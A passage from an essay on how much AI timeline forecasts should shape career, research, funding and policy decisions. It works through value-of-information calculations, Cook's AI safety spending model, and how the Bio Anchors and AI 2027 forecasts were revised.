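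A campaign can have a goal that suits every timeline and still need timelines to choose its tactics. Some supporters of Elmore's own organisation, for example, think that protests and local organising take too long, and that it should try to go viral on social media instead. She disagrees because protests attract attention, including online, long before they become large. Her argument is good, but it is partly about how soon protests produce results.

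### When to study and when to act

One commenter on Brundage's post reported saying, about once a week, that a career or community-building decision depended on AI timelines. People in policy tend to have the most influence late in their careers, while technical researchers can contribute earlier, so technical work is the better choice if advanced AI arrives early. Early arrival also gives community organisers reason to look for a few very promising technical researchers, while somewhat later arrival leaves time to train more people in policy.

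Whether to study first or go straight to work can depend on when advanced AI arrives. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) considers someone who could start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027 or take a policy job then. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful. If the work stops mattering at the end of 2033, seven years without the degree are worth as much as five years with it, since 5 × 1.4 = 7.

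The same calculation works for other choices between starting now and preparing first. If preparation takes *L* years and multiplies the value of each later year by *k*, and the work stops mattering after *T* years, then preparing is better when *k*(*T* − *L*) > *T*, or *T* > *kL*/(*k* − 1). For the master's, the threshold is seven years. Suppose an author could spend two years writing a book that would then have three times as much influence each year as the articles they would otherwise write. The book is better if more than three years remain.

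A single date is too crude, however, so tlevin prefers to ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some of those decisions will come before AI research is fully automated and some after. According to tlevin, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave roughly the shares in the second column below. tlevin then multiplied each share by a rough estimate of leverage, meaning how much good the person's work would do in that period.

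| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Before the adjustment, the student should take the master's. The student misses the 15% of decisions that come before 2029 but gains 40% on the 45% that come between 2029 and 2036, which is a gain of 18 points. In this example, the degree makes no difference after 2036. After the adjustment, the student would give up 44 points to gain about 17, so should take the job.

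Work may have more leverage if AGI comes soon, because fewer other people will have had time to address the problem and it is easier to tell which companies and governments matter. But tlevin says the multipliers may be completely wrong, since they come from survey answers to a slightly different question. The result depends on them, because the master's stops being worthwhile once the multiplier for the period before 2029 exceeds 1.2. If the multiplier is 3, the degree is worthwhile only if the share of decisions before 2029 falls from 15% to about 7%, with the difference going to 2029–2036. So a better estimate of leverage would help this student more than a slightly better timeline.

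The example also helps explain why Brundage and the commenter had such different experiences. Without the leverage adjustment, the two options differ by only 3 points out of 100, so a small change in the forecast could reverse the choice, but choosing the wrong option makes little difference. Someone can therefore find that timelines affect their decisions every week without being much worse off for having an inaccurate forecast.

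### Should people plan for the scenarios where they can do most good?

People sometimes argue that they should concentrate on short timelines, even if long ones are more likely, because their work would matter more if AGI came soon. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill examine this argument in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note that compares scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

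If advanced AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading US companies would very likely build it first, progress would then be very fast, and governments would have had little time to prepare. If it arrives in 2035, society would have had nearly a decade to get used to AI at its early-2026 level or better, and a different company, a government project or China might be in the lead. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation would probably be slower.

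Some choices depend on when advanced AI arrives. Encouraging high-school students to work on AI safety is much less useful if AI research is automated by 2027. Supporting candidates for junior political office makes more sense if they have until 2035 or 2045 to reach a more powerful position. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if there is no time to develop new techniques.

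To decide how much weight to give each scenario, one needs both its probability and the leverage someone would have if it happened. Taylor and MacAskill estimate only the leverage. They separate two ways of improving the long-term future:

- Someone can reduce the risk that AI takes over. The benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- Someone can make a future without a takeover better, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

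Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Many discussions of leverage consider only how much someone could reduce the risk. To estimate how well the future would go, they each gave probabilities for four things they think a near-best future requires. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the conditions in the rows above it have been met.

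| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and bargain successfully | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
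| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

The last row is meant to be the product of the four probabilities, on a scale where 1 represents a near-best future. Taylor's figures are several times higher than MacAskill's, mainly because Taylor is much more optimistic about people's values. But they agree that 2035 is the best of the three scenarios. In their estimates, the future is worth about 30–50% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, and about 55–90% more than if it is automated by 2045. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would lower the 90% figure to about 75%.)

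The 2027 scenario does worse than the 2035 one mainly because very fast progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and the 2045 scenario does worse mainly because China and other authoritarian governments would be more likely to control the future. Taylor guesses that extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely if China gains decisive power over everyone else, compared with 7–22% for a coup if the United States does. Someone who thinks Taylor overestimates the risk with China, or underestimates it with the United States, would see less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045.

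By these ratios, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do better to focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. If AGI comes soon, such people will be scarce and there will be no time to train more. Funders are in the opposite position, because organisations need time to hire and grow, which makes even tens of billions of dollars hard to spend well within a year or two. With more time, funders could expand projects gradually and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI systems to do safety research. The note therefore recommends that funders who want to prevent an AI takeover focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

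Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people working to improve a future without a takeover focus instead on later dates, such as 2045. They think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because society will have had more time to prepare, and they are unsure whether these people could improve that future more on short or long timelines.

They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have made the short timeline look best, they add. The numbers alone are therefore not a good enough reason to choose a career. The note is more useful for showing that two people can agree completely about AI timelines and still be right to prepare for different dates. Delaney makes the same point in *What timelines to act on*, suggesting that people already in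 AI companies or important government jobs focus on very short timelines while high-school students focus on longer ones.

A researcher who compares leverage across scenarios still needs to forecast how likely each one is. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by one point in the 2035 scenario, and that the future is worth 40% more in the 2035 scenario. The researcher then has about 1.4 times as much leverage in the 2027 scenario (2 ÷ 1.4), so it is the better focus only if it is at least 70% as likely as the 2035 scenario. The researcher should focus on 2027 if the two scenarios have probabilities of 30% and 40%, but on 2035 if the probabilities are 10% and 40%. By December 2026, the 2027 scenario also leaves only about a year to act, so a researcher who is not yet ready to contribute may have little leverage in it.

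Delaney also argues that it is easier to prepare for an early date and later switch to a longer plan than to do the reverse. This is a good reason to start urgent work first. The argument is weaker for projects such as building a research community or training students, where spending more money at the end cannot make up for lost years.

### The sceptics' thresholds in late 2026

Wentworth wrote in 2022 that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that AI would not "take off" within 18 months. Their estimates therefore had little bearing on whether to start implementing the best alignment idea. Many forecasts fall between June 2028 and December 2031, which are 18 months and five years after December 2026.

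The dates from Kokotajlo and Demis Hassabis, described in the first section, are both well within five years. According to tlevin, Greenblatt's forecasts imply about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Even Erdil, who expects a much longer wait, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. These forecasts concern different events, and none matches Wentworth's "takeoff" exactly. But a 20% chance of something so close to it in little more than two years is hard to call trivial, so by Wentworth's rule, timelines now matter to alignment researchers.

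Whether AGI will arrive in 2045 or 2060 still makes little difference to most of the decisions above, but the chance that it arrives in the next few years now makes a lot. Greenblatt similarly doesn't think it matters much whether the median is 6 or 15 years away, but he thinks it matters more whether the chance of fully automating AI research within three years is 20% or 50%. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ by about that much.

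AI's progress in software work favours Wentworth's argument. He accepted that the threshold would fall below 18 months if AI helped people implement an alignment idea more quickly. Building and testing an idea may already take less time than it did in 2022. If so, researchers can wait longer before they commit to one, although deciding whether it is safe to rely on may take as long as before.

People applying Wentworth's rule also shouldn't act just because a predicted date is near. Another commenter on his essay, ryan_b, warned that people who start building for that reason may create the race they fear. It would be safer to watch for the developments the forecast was based on and act when they happen.

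Brundage's argument has held up better for broad aims than for the allocation of money and people. Companies should assess risks carefully on any timeline, and governments still need competent staff. But in 2022, his example of a reasonable forecast was that AGI would probably arrive this century, though probably not in the next few years. AGI within a few years is now a serious possibility, so a government may have to choose between a law that would take four years and a weaker measure it could introduce immediately.

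The table gives approximate points at which these choices would change. The degree and book rows use the assumptions from the examples above. The legislation row is based on a delay of about four years, slightly longer than the AI Act took to enter into force.

| Decision | Approximate threshold | Would probably change the choice | Would probably not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree: take a two-year master's or start work now | 7 years | AGI in 5 years rather than 10 | 10 years rather than 20 |
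| Book: write a book or publish articles now | 3 years | 2 years rather than 5 | 5 years rather than 15 |
| Research agenda: build the best current alignment idea or look for a better one | 18 months | 1 year rather than 3 | 10 years rather than 30 |
| Research agenda: specialise in transformers or in theory that applies more widely | 10 years | 5 years rather than 20 | 3 years rather than 7 |
| Grant schedule: spend quickly or build up projects over a decade | Between 2 and 10 years | 2 years rather than 10 | 30 years rather than 100 |
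| Legislation: seek a new law or faster, weaker measures | 4 years | 2 years rather than 6 | 5 years rather than 7 |

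## How much is a better forecast worth?

Even when a decision depends on the date of AGI, a better forecast may cost more than it is worth. Health economists face the same problem when they decide whether a medical trial is worth funding, and they have a standard way to calculate the answer. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains it for public health modellers, but the method works for any choice between plans.

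### The formula

The value of information is the expected value of the best choice someone can make after a study, minus the expected value of the best choice they can make without it:

*V* = Σₛ *P*(*s*) × maxₐ *E*[*U*(*a*) | *s*] − maxₐ *E*[*U*(*a*)]

- *V* is the value of the study, before subtracting its cost.
- *a* is one of the available plans, and *U*(*a*) is its payoff, which depends on when AGI arrives.
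- *E* is the expected value, meaning the average over possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities.
- *s* is a possible result of the study, and *P*(*s*) is the chance of that result, as judged before the study begins.
- *E*[*U*(*a*) | *s*] is the expected payoff of plan *a* once the result is known.
- maxₐ means "take the plan with the highest value", and Σₛ means "add up over all possible results".

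*Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* calculates how much it would be worth to know the truth with certainty (called "perfect information") when choosing between usual care and two new technologies. No real study can be worth more than perfect information, so a study that costs more than that isn't worth doing, however good it is.

### Two plans and an uncertain date

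Suppose a funder must choose between a fast plan and a slow plan. On an arbitrary scale of benefit, the fast plan scores 10 if AGI arrives within five years ("soon") and 4 if it arrives later. The slow plan scores 2 if AGI arrives soon and 9 if it arrives later.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives a real example of a fast plan. Someone who expects AGI very soon might want AI companies to adopt extreme security, even if it makes life unpleasant for their staff. If AGI is far away, the same measure would have serious drawbacks. It would slow technological progress, and companies might later abandon strict security because they found it so onerous.

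If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives soon, the fast plan is worth 4 + 6*p* and the slow plan is worth 9 − 7*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 5/13, or about 38.5%.

| Chance of "soon" | Fast plan | Slow plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.80 | 6.90 | Slow |
| 37% | 6.22 | 6.41 | Slow |
| 40% | 6.40 | 6.20 | Fast |
| 43% | 6.58 | 5.99 | Fast |
| 50% | 7.00 | 5.50 | Fast |
| 60% | 7.60 | 4.80 | Fast |
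| 70% | 8.20 | 4.10 | Fast |
| 80% | 8.80 | 3.40 | Fast |

Suppose the funder's current estimate is 40%. Without a study, the funder should choose the fast plan, which is worth 6.4. With perfect knowledge, the funder would choose the fast plan in the 40% of cases where AGI arrives soon and the slow plan in the other 60%. That is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4, so perfect knowledge is worth 3.0.

A more realistic study might be equally likely to move the estimate to 30% or to 50%. At 30% the funder switches to the slow plan, worth 6.9, and at 50% the funder keeps the fast plan, worth 7.0. The average is 6.95, so the study is worth 0.55. The possible new estimates have to average to the current one, because a funder who expects a study to raise the estimate should raise it already.

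This study would be worth almost a fifth as much as perfect knowledge even if it weren't very accurate, pointing towards "soon" 62.5% of the time when AGI is coming soon and about 42% of the time when it isn't.

A study that moves the estimate only to 37% or 43% is worth much less. The average is (6.41 + 6.58) ÷ 2 = 6.495, a gain of about 0.1. If the funder starts at 70%, a study that moves the estimate to 60% or 80% is worth nothing, because the fast plan is better either way.

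In this last case, if the estimate falls from 70% to 60%, the expected value of the fast plan falls from 8.2 to 7.6, which could be mistaken for harm done by the study. Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that the change in expected value before and after learning something can be misleading. The right comparison for a particular result is between the plan the funder now chooses and the plan the funder would have chosen anyway, both judged by the new estimate. Here the two plans are the same, so the study has neither helped nor harmed.

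*Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* gives an extreme real example, from charity research, of better information being worth very little. It estimates the value of knowing the exact cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, when choosing between it and other charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. By this estimate, each dollar spent on finding out would be justified only if the decision involved $7 trillion. GiveDirectly is almost certainly less cost-effective than the alternatives, so more precise knowledge would hardly ever change the choice.

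### Small updates and rare surprises

If the funder's current estimate is 40%, a study that moves it by one point, to 39% or 41%, is also worth nothing, because both are above 38.5%. A hundred such studies in a row would move the estimate by about eight points on average and together would be worth about 0.4, but a funder who judged each study separately would reject all of them.

Economists have debated how general this pattern is. According to *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. Useful information must then bring increasing returns at some point. Whitmeyer argues in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. The two-plan example shows why the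 measure matters. If a study has a 10% chance of settling the question and otherwise teaches the funder nothing, it is worth 0.3. A study with a 20% chance is worth 0.6, so even the smallest such study has some value.

So a study can be worthwhile even if it will probably confirm what the funder already thinks. Suppose the funder's estimate is 70%, and a study has a 10% chance of lowering it to 20% and a 90% chance of raising it to about 76%. At 20%, the slow plan is better than the fast one by 2.4, and a 10% chance of that gain makes the study worth 0.24. The study that moved the estimate to 60% or 80% was worth nothing.

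Large surprises do happen in AI forecasting. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. After METR's report, everyone in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

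The value of a study also depends on what other plans are available. Suppose the funder could adopt a mixed plan that pays 7 if AGI arrives soon and 7.5 if it arrives later. At 40%, this plan is worth 7.3. That is more than the 6.95 the funder could expect from choosing between the fast and slow plans after the 30%-or-50% study. The mixed plan is also the best of the three at both 30% and 50%, so the study now has no value, though perfect knowledge is still worth 2.1.

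Some plans are useful, at least in part, whether AGI comes soon or later. Forethought points out that people who work on problems suited to short timelines also build a research community, which can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. A better forecast is worth more to someone who has no good plan of this kind.

### Subtracting the cost

Suppose each plan's payoff is proportional to the money or time the funder puts into it. If the study takes 5% of the budget, the funder can expect 0.95 × 6.95 = 6.60, which is better than the 6.4 expected from choosing the fast plan without a study. If the study takes 10%, the funder can expect only 6.26 and would do better to skip it. The break-even point is (6.95 − 6.4) ÷ 6.95, or 7.9% of the budget.

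| Current estimate | The study moves it to | Value of the study | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% or 100% | 3.0 | 32% of the budget |
| 40% | 30% or 50% | 0.55 | 7.9% |
| 40% | 37% or 43% | 0.095 | 1.5% |
| 70% | 60% or 80% | 0 | Nothing |

For someone planning their next five years of work, 7.9% is nearly five months, so doing the 0.55 study themselves is worthwhile if it takes three months but not if it takes six. The limit may be lower in practice, because a delay does more damage to a plan that has to work quickly.

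For a foundation with $100 million to allocate, 7.9% is $7.9 million. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so the foundation should worry much more about the forecast's accuracy than its cost. AI forecasters now do as well as the best humans on ordinary questions and are far more convenient, but both have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI then solved one.

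### One study, a thousand users

A published forecast can inform many decisions but has to be paid for only once. Health economists routinely account for this kind of reuse. *The Cost-Effectiveness and Value of Information of Three Influenza Vaccination Dosing Strategies* calculates the value of better information for treating one patient with HIV, then notes that doctors can use the same information for every patient who might benefit. Jackson and colleagues likewise multiply the value per person by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in future, before subtracting the cost of the study.

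Suppose a thousand people face the two-plan choice, each with the same budget and an estimate of 40%. A study that costs 10% of one person's budget isn't worth buying alone. If they all split the cost equally, each pays 0.01% of a budget and gains almost the full 0.55. The group could spend up to 79 people's budgets on the study and still break even. But nobody will pay for it if each person considers only their own benefit.

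This is a strong argument for some shared timeline research, but the gain is easy to overstate. Suppose only 100 of the thousand start at 40%, and the other 900 start at 70% and would choose the fast plan whatever the study found. The total value then falls from 550 to 55.

Each user also has to spend time reading the study and deciding whether to trust it. If this takes 1% of each person's budget, or more than two weeks of a five-year plan, the 900 people who change nothing lose about 74 between them. The other 100 gain only about 48 after allowing for their own reading time, so the group would have been better off without the study. If a good summary cuts the reading time to about a day, the 900 lose about 7 and the 100 gain about 54. A forecaster can add a lot of value by writing briefly and saying whose decisions the result could change.

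The calculation also assumes that one person's switch to the slow plan doesn't make switching less valuable for the others. If all thousand people switch, the best slow projects may not be able to use all the extra money or staff. A second study would spread its cost over as many users as the first, but its value depends on what it adds to their knowledge, and it is worth nothing to them if it only repeats what they already know.

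### Cook's model of AI safety spending

The payoffs in the two-plan example are invented. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (16 December 2022), Tristan Cook tried to estimate realistic payoffs for a funder who wants AGI to go well, using a model developed with Guillaume Corlouer earlier that year.

The funder in the model decides how much to spend each year on AI safety research and on influence over AI developers. Both make the world better prepared, which raises the chance that AGI goes well. Unspent money grows, so a funder who spends too quickly loses years of growth, while one who spends too slowly may still have most of the money when AGI arrives.

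Cook compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, to a medium one, with a median of 2039. The medium timeline was the Metaculus community forecast at the time. For each timeline, Cook found the best spending schedule and then calculated how well it would do if the other timeline were correct. A second version of the model replaces money with "capacity", which includes skills, people and trust. A community can keep building capacity or use it up on work that reduces risk immediately.

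The table gives Cook's results for a medium level of difficulty in making AGI go well. The scores are probabilities of success, discounted by 2% a year.

| Version | Correct timeline | Score if the funder planned for the other one | Score if the funder planned for the correct one | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
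| Capacity | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

In both versions, the larger gain goes to someone who was sure that AGI was coming soon and learns that it will take longer. This is probably because early spending gives up growth, and the longer AGI takes, the more that growth would have been worth. Cook's summary swaps the directions, giving 40% for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for moving from short to medium. That appears to be a slip, because the detailed scores and Cook's own discussion both support the table.

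These percentages show how much someone gains by moving from certainty in the wrong timeline to certainty in the right one. They are not values of information as the formula defines them, because a person who is certain expects to learn nothing from a study. The scores can still give a rough value for someone who is unsure. Suppose a funder thinks the two timelines are equally likely. The schedule for short timelines then has an expected score of 0.170, and the one for medium timelines has 0.175. If the funder could find out which timeline was correct, the expected score would be 0.1925, 10% higher than 0.175. The true gain would be smaller, because a schedule designed for even odds would score higher than 0.175. In the capacity version, the same calculation gives a gain of at most 6%.

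A gain of a few per cent can still be worth a lot to a large funder. In a separate test of the original model, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) found that 10% more starting money improved the score by only about 5%. The modelled funder started with $4 billion, so at that rate, information that improved the score by 0.1% would be worth roughly $8 million.

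Cook found little or no gain when the probability of the short timeline changed by less than ten percentage points. Even moving between 40% and 60% made very little difference. Cook's funder can adjust spending gradually, whereas in the two-plan example a small update can make the funder switch to a completely different plan. Spending slightly more or less than the best rate does hardly any harm. As a rule of thumb for such problems, halving the error reduces the loss to about a quarter.

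The best spending rate also changes much more when the median date for AGI moves from 2030 to 2040 than when it moves from 2040 to 2050. At medium difficulty, Cook and Corlouer recommended spending about 30% of the funder's capital a year for the rest of the 2020s if the median was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050.

The choice of model can matter as much as the timeline. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model in which the best spending rate is only 5% a year for the first decade, even if AGI is expected within about ten years. As in Cook and Corlouer's work, funders should spend faster on shorter timelines, but Cook and Corlouer's rate is six times as high. Cook also thought that funders could gain about as much by correcting their spending rate as by correcting a badly mistaken timeline. Funders were spending at most 3%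 a year in 2022, which was too little on either of Cook's timelines, so they could have begun to correct their rate without a better forecast.

### Time lost to deliberation

Cook used a separate model for people who spend their own time thinking about timelines. It compares the work they give up while thinking with the extra work they get done afterwards by following a better plan. The model covers only thinking through existing arguments, and Cook advises readers to take it with "a massive grain of salt".

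The calculation is the same as for the master's degree in the previous section. If AGI is *N* years away and the new plan is better by a proportion *g*, deliberation is worthwhile only if it takes less than *gN*/(1 + *g*) years. For someone who wrongly expected a long wait in 2022, when AGI was five years away, the limit is ten months if the new plan is 20% better. For someone who wrongly expected AGI soon, when it was 17 years away, the limit is more than four years if the new plan is 35% better. The second person has more to gain from deliberating because they have longer to use the better plan.

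Both limits assume that deliberation leads to a large change of mind, so people have to consider how likely that is before they start. In Cook's example, someone puts the chance of the short timeline at 60%. They expect that deliberation has a 50% chance of moving them to 80%, a 25% chance of leaving them at 60%, and a 25% chance of moving them to 20%. If they stay at 60%, they have gained nothing for the time they used.

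The limit also shrinks as AGI gets closer. If AGI is one year away, a 20% improvement justifies only two months of thought, and a 1% improvement justifies less than four days.

### Which assumptions have dated

Cook says the results rest on guesses. The original model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each and "sometimes no more". A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount rate was far too high for risks unrelated to AI, and asked whether one result was absurd enough to discredit the model. In the capacity version, the recommended effort peaks after the most likely year for AGI.

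The hypothetical forecaster in the first section helps explain that result. They thought 2028 was the most likely year for AGI but gave a 78% chance that it would come later or never. Someone who used up all their capacity for 2028 would probably have nothing left when AGI arrived.

The estimate of starting capital was soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer based it on the wealth of donors connected with the effective altruism movement, which they put at $32.3 billion. Of this, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. Without his fortune, the same method would give about $2.3 billion for AI safety. In Cook and Corlouer's test, halving the starting money lowered the score by 31%, from 0.317 to 0.219. That is a larger proportional loss than the funder in the money version suffers by planning for the wrong timeline. They also assumed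 that the money would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over time.

Both timelines need replacing too. The short one gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2025, which has passed. The Metaculus forecast has shortened by about nine years, and in 2026 its median for the first general AI system was November 2030. But *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 in June 2026. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. A funder today might therefore have to choose between medians of 2030 and 2050. That gap is wider than the one Cook studied, though different definitions account for some of it.

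The model also treats safety research as independent of AI's abilities. Cook and Corlouer expected this assumption to make little difference overall, but it is harder to accept now that AI is speeding up AI research. If AI also speeds up safety research, a dollar may buy more of it next year than today, which is a reason to save some money even if timelines are short.

Finally, in Cook's model, the funder can't change when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer thought this limitation mattered little because funders had little power to delay AGI, especially if it was coming soon. Lifland and colleagues now call for AI companies to pause or substantially slow their most advanced work. A funder who supports that campaign hopes to delay AGI, and the model leaves out the value of doing so.

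## Can more research narrow the uncertainty?

A timeline study is worth paying for only if it can change an estimate and the new estimate deserves more trust. Specialists have now published and revised enough forecasts for outsiders to check whether that happens. Three of the best-known efforts are a 2020 model based on the human brain, a scenario published in 2025, and a chart of AI abilities that METR has extended since March 2025. Nobody can yet score their forecasts of AGI, but people can score their assumptions and interim predictions, and see how far the forecast dates have moved.

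### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when AI developers would have enough computation to train an AGI. To estimate how much they would need, she used several "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs, or the total performed by all animal brains during evolution. To estimate how much they would have, she combined growth in spending, falling chip prices and better algorithms that let developers get the same result from less computation. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute. The model's median date was in the early 2050s.

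*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that most of Cotra's model held up. AI did improve mainly because developers used more computation, and she came close on spending and chip prices. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and a few smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

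A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the best system of 2020. Developers get there in about 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and in under 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. A tenfold mistake about the requirement moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster. The growth rate mattered far more than the stranger anchors, which took up much of the critics' effort.

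Cotra said she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, then lowered the paper's rate of progress because she thought progress towards AGI might be slower. Later research found that the apparent rate varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the image task was an easy one. When John Crox put newer figures into a 2023 extension of the model, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

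Research can correct a large error, but this correction depended on data from 2020 to 2025, which Cotra could not have had. The 2030 date is also unconfirmed, and although it agrees with what many forecasters now expect, they could be wrong too. One reader of the retrospective suspected that social pressure had shaped the original answer, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The reply was that she'd had only one good study to work from. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. A model with this many uncertain inputs can produce a wide range of dates without anyone acting in bad faith.

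The model's stated uncertainty may have misled planners more than its median did. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, instead of ranges.

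### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes the events its authors expected and gives figures that people could later check. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The authors' own forecasts were less definite. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and 2028 when they published.

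In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario. By its preferred method, it found that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
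| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event due 21 months after publication would take 32 months. The jump from automated coding to superintelligence would then start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power to slow, so they moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

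The grade depends heavily on how one averages. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. Progress on METR's time horizons was 104% of the expected pace according to the trajectory from the forecasting group's model, or 66% according to the one on its published graph, which contained an error. In August the forecasting group raised the overall grade to 70–90%, after dropping some older predictions.

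The group's forecasts also moved repeatedly, becoming later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The table tracks Kokotajlo's forecasts. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more advanced AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
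|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

Part of the April change came from measurement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites new models and a faster trend in METR's data. But Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what the measurements mean. A new Claude model had impressed him, so he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

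By August the group had three ways to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on AI companies' revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer from all three, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic, described in the previous section, surprised the whole group.

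Eli Lifland's experience was similar. In 2025 his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he thought his own date looked better, but by November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind this last revision. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The twofold speedup was METR's best estimate, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 for AI's effect also depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the speedup were 1.3 instead,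 the same share would put AI's effect at only about 1.2.

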